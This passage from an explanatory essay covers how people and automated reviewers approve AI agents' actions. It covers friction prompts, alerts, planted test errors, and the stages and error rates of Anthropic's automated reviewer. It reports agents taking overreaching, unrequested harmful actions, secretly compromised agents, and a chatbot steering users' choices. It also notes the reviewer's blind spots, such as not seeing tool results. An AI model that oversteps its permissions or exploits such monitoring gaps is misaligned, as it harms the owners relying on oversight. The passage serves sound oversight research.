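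The fourth screen took about twice as long as the first. For a seller with 30 requests, that adds eight and a half minutes a day, which seems reasonable. The fourth screen also led people to refuse a few more legitimate requests. A larger concern is that the benefit may not last. These volunteers had good reason to read carefully because every second request was malicious. Someone who sees one harmful request a month may soon skip the extra sentence.

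A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps increased participants' confidence, especially when they were wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who worked with a coding agent. When the agent's program had a fault but still passed the automatic checks, participants often missed the fault while feeling sure of their work. They readily noticed faults that made the checks fail.

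Owners can use this by having software flag errors that are easy to miss. If an email quotes $720 for 40 chairs at $180 each, a line of ordinary code can do the multiplication and put a warning beside the total, so the seller doesn't have to spot the missing digit unaided.

### Deliberate friction

Friction means making the approver think before the action can go ahead. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried friction on 199 people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that friction made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but that the most effective versions were often the ones they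 found most frustrating.

That experiment tested advice, not agents that act. Ghosh and colleagues came closer by testing friction on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. One group answered a question about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose its questions by how helpful reviewers think they are.

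A question like this could help the chair seller review the agent's plan to raise prices and email 60 customers. If asked what the plan assumes about those customers, the seller might remember the two with fixed-price contracts. Answering the same question for every payment reminder would be a nuisance.

Requiring a written reason looks less promising. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on people whose chatbot was steering them towards particular choices. A well-timed warning cut the share who followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, 63.0% followed the chatbot, which was not clearly better than having no warning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. A seller with 30 boxes to fill in each day would probably start doing so within days.

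Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions directly in *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with secretly compromised agents. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start spotted a problem, compared with 20% of those who saw constant reminders and 25% of those who got alerts that interrupted their work. The last two groups had only 60 people each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

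The alerts helped much more when checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% in a task with a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% in a task with email. An alert on a payment to a new account should therefore show the old and new account numbers side by side, so the seller doesn't have to look for the last invoice.

People who had missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign of a careful system.

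### Rotation, practice and known test cases

Mitchell and colleagues list further ways to support approvers, drawn mostly from research on automation, attention and fatigue. These include breaks, rotation between tasks or people, regular practice without the agent, and known errors planted among the real requests. They argue for these measures but don't test them on people who approve agents' actions.

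Rotating approvers would work well if Turan's curve were right. One approver with a capacity of 25 would catch about 87% of dangerous actions spread evenly over 50 requests, while two fresh approvers who took 25 each would catch them all. But this assumes the second person is equally good at the job. The bookkeeper may be able to check a payment but not know that a certain customer always gets a discount. A company with only one qualified approver can't rotate, so breaks and fewer requests are more realistic there.

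Practicing without the agent is meant to keep reviewers from losing their skills. The seller could price one unusual order a week by hand before opening the agent's quote. This takes perhaps half an hour, and comparing the two prices would also test the agent.

There is stronger evidence that planted errors can measure reviewers' reliability than that they improve it. Anthropic used them to measure its testers' catch rate, but didn't test whether people who expect such errors become more careful.

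An owner could take the same measurement at work. Suppose the software plants one false request each working day, such as a supplier payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, and the owner catches 18 of the first 30, or 60%. The true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, but the owner would still learn far more from this rough figure than from a 97% approval rate.

The software must never carry out a planted request, even if the seller approves it. It must also keep the seller's answers to planted requests out of any record the agent learns from. Otherwise, a mistaken approval of a planted payment to a stranger would count as evidence that the seller wants to make such payments.

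When employees approve an agent's actions, planting errors to test them is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that managers could use the same data to judge performance. Employees might then concentrate on recognising the tests. The company should decide how it will use the results before it plants any errors.

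Simulated attacks could also serve as training. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the people who noticed a problem after reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't follow up to see whether they were.

### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's automated reviewer for its coding agent spends little effort on most actions and more on the doubtful ones:

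1. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which a person can inspect and undo later, and narrow actions that the user has already permitted.
2. **A fast filter.** A language model gives a yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. **A slower second judgment.** If the filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons through the decision.
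4. **Return to a person.** A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another way. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second judgment cut this false-positive rate to 0.4%, but it also cleared some actions that should have stayed blocked. On 52 real overreaching actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both steps.

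Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes, because harmful actions are so rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. If the reviewer blocks about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, five blocks in six are false alarms. A person who had to review every block would soon learn that approving the action is usually right. Letting the agent try another route first spares the person most of these decisions.

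For the same reason, a count of blocks doesn't show how useful the reviewer is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But with a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision. Without the tool results, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. In a version for the chair company, it might see a payment to an account ending in 4417 without knowing whether that number came from the invoice. For payments, ordinary code would have to compare the account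 number with the one on the invoice.

These error rates are for the version of the reviewer that Anthropic described in March 2026. The safety company Apollo Research later tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Results from real sessions

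The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November 2026 the automated reviewer was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so its performance in ordinary use matters a good deal. The main evidence of that performance is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

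Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, because a safety system picked them out as worth a closer look. If it picks differently in the two modes, the percentages can differ even when the risk is the same. Here is an invented case:

| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
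| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Both modes are equally dangerous in this example, yet the last row matches Anthropic's figures. The safety system might flag a larger share of automated sessions, since they tend to run longer and contain more actions. If it flagged a smaller share instead, the true advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't tell which applies. Grading a random sample from each mode would remove this problem, though it would take many thousands of sessions to find enough serious harm. Users would still have chosen their own mode, so the sessions could differ for reasons other than the mode itself.

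### The owner's say

The most basic objection to automated review is that it takes the decision away from the person whose money, customers or data are at stake. Whether an action is too risky is partly a matter of taste. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, each time playing a reviewer with a different attitude. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. A single automated reviewer applies one level of caution, which may not match the owner's.

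The owner may also lose track of what the agent does. They can read the record afterwards, but several practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or contained too much information.

Defenders of automated review reply that it frees the owner's attention for the few decisions that need it. The owner can also guide the review in advance. Anthropic lets users list the places they trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. An organisation can also name actions that the reviewer must never allow, even if a user requests them.

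A written policy does carry the owner's wishes into decisions they never see, but the claim about attention is weaker. It assumes that people use the time they save to read the remaining requests more carefully, and in Yan's study, the participants who had a screening model did no better on the requests they saw.

It may help to choose those requests by what the program can't determine. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the share of malicious test runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 43% to 5% for one agent and from 48% to 6% for another. Both agents ran on small models, and the monitor normally had complete records. When the researchers withheld some of the records, an agent completed only 77% of its legitimate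 tasks, because so many verdicts were unknown. They suggest sending such cases to a person and stating which fact is missing. For example, the software might tell the seller that it couldn't trace where an attachment came from, which the seller may know.

Anthropic says that its automated reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It concedes that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

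Anthropic gives this advice even though its own testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An owner who gets one request a week to change a live database has more at stake than a paid tester, and hasn't just answered 50 other prompts. The owner still shouldn't rely on remembering to step in. Anthropic's software applies permission rules before the automated reviewer sees an action, so a rule can require a person to approve every change to the live database, even changes the reviewer would have allowed. The chair seller could use the same kind of rule for payments to a new account and deletions from the customer list.
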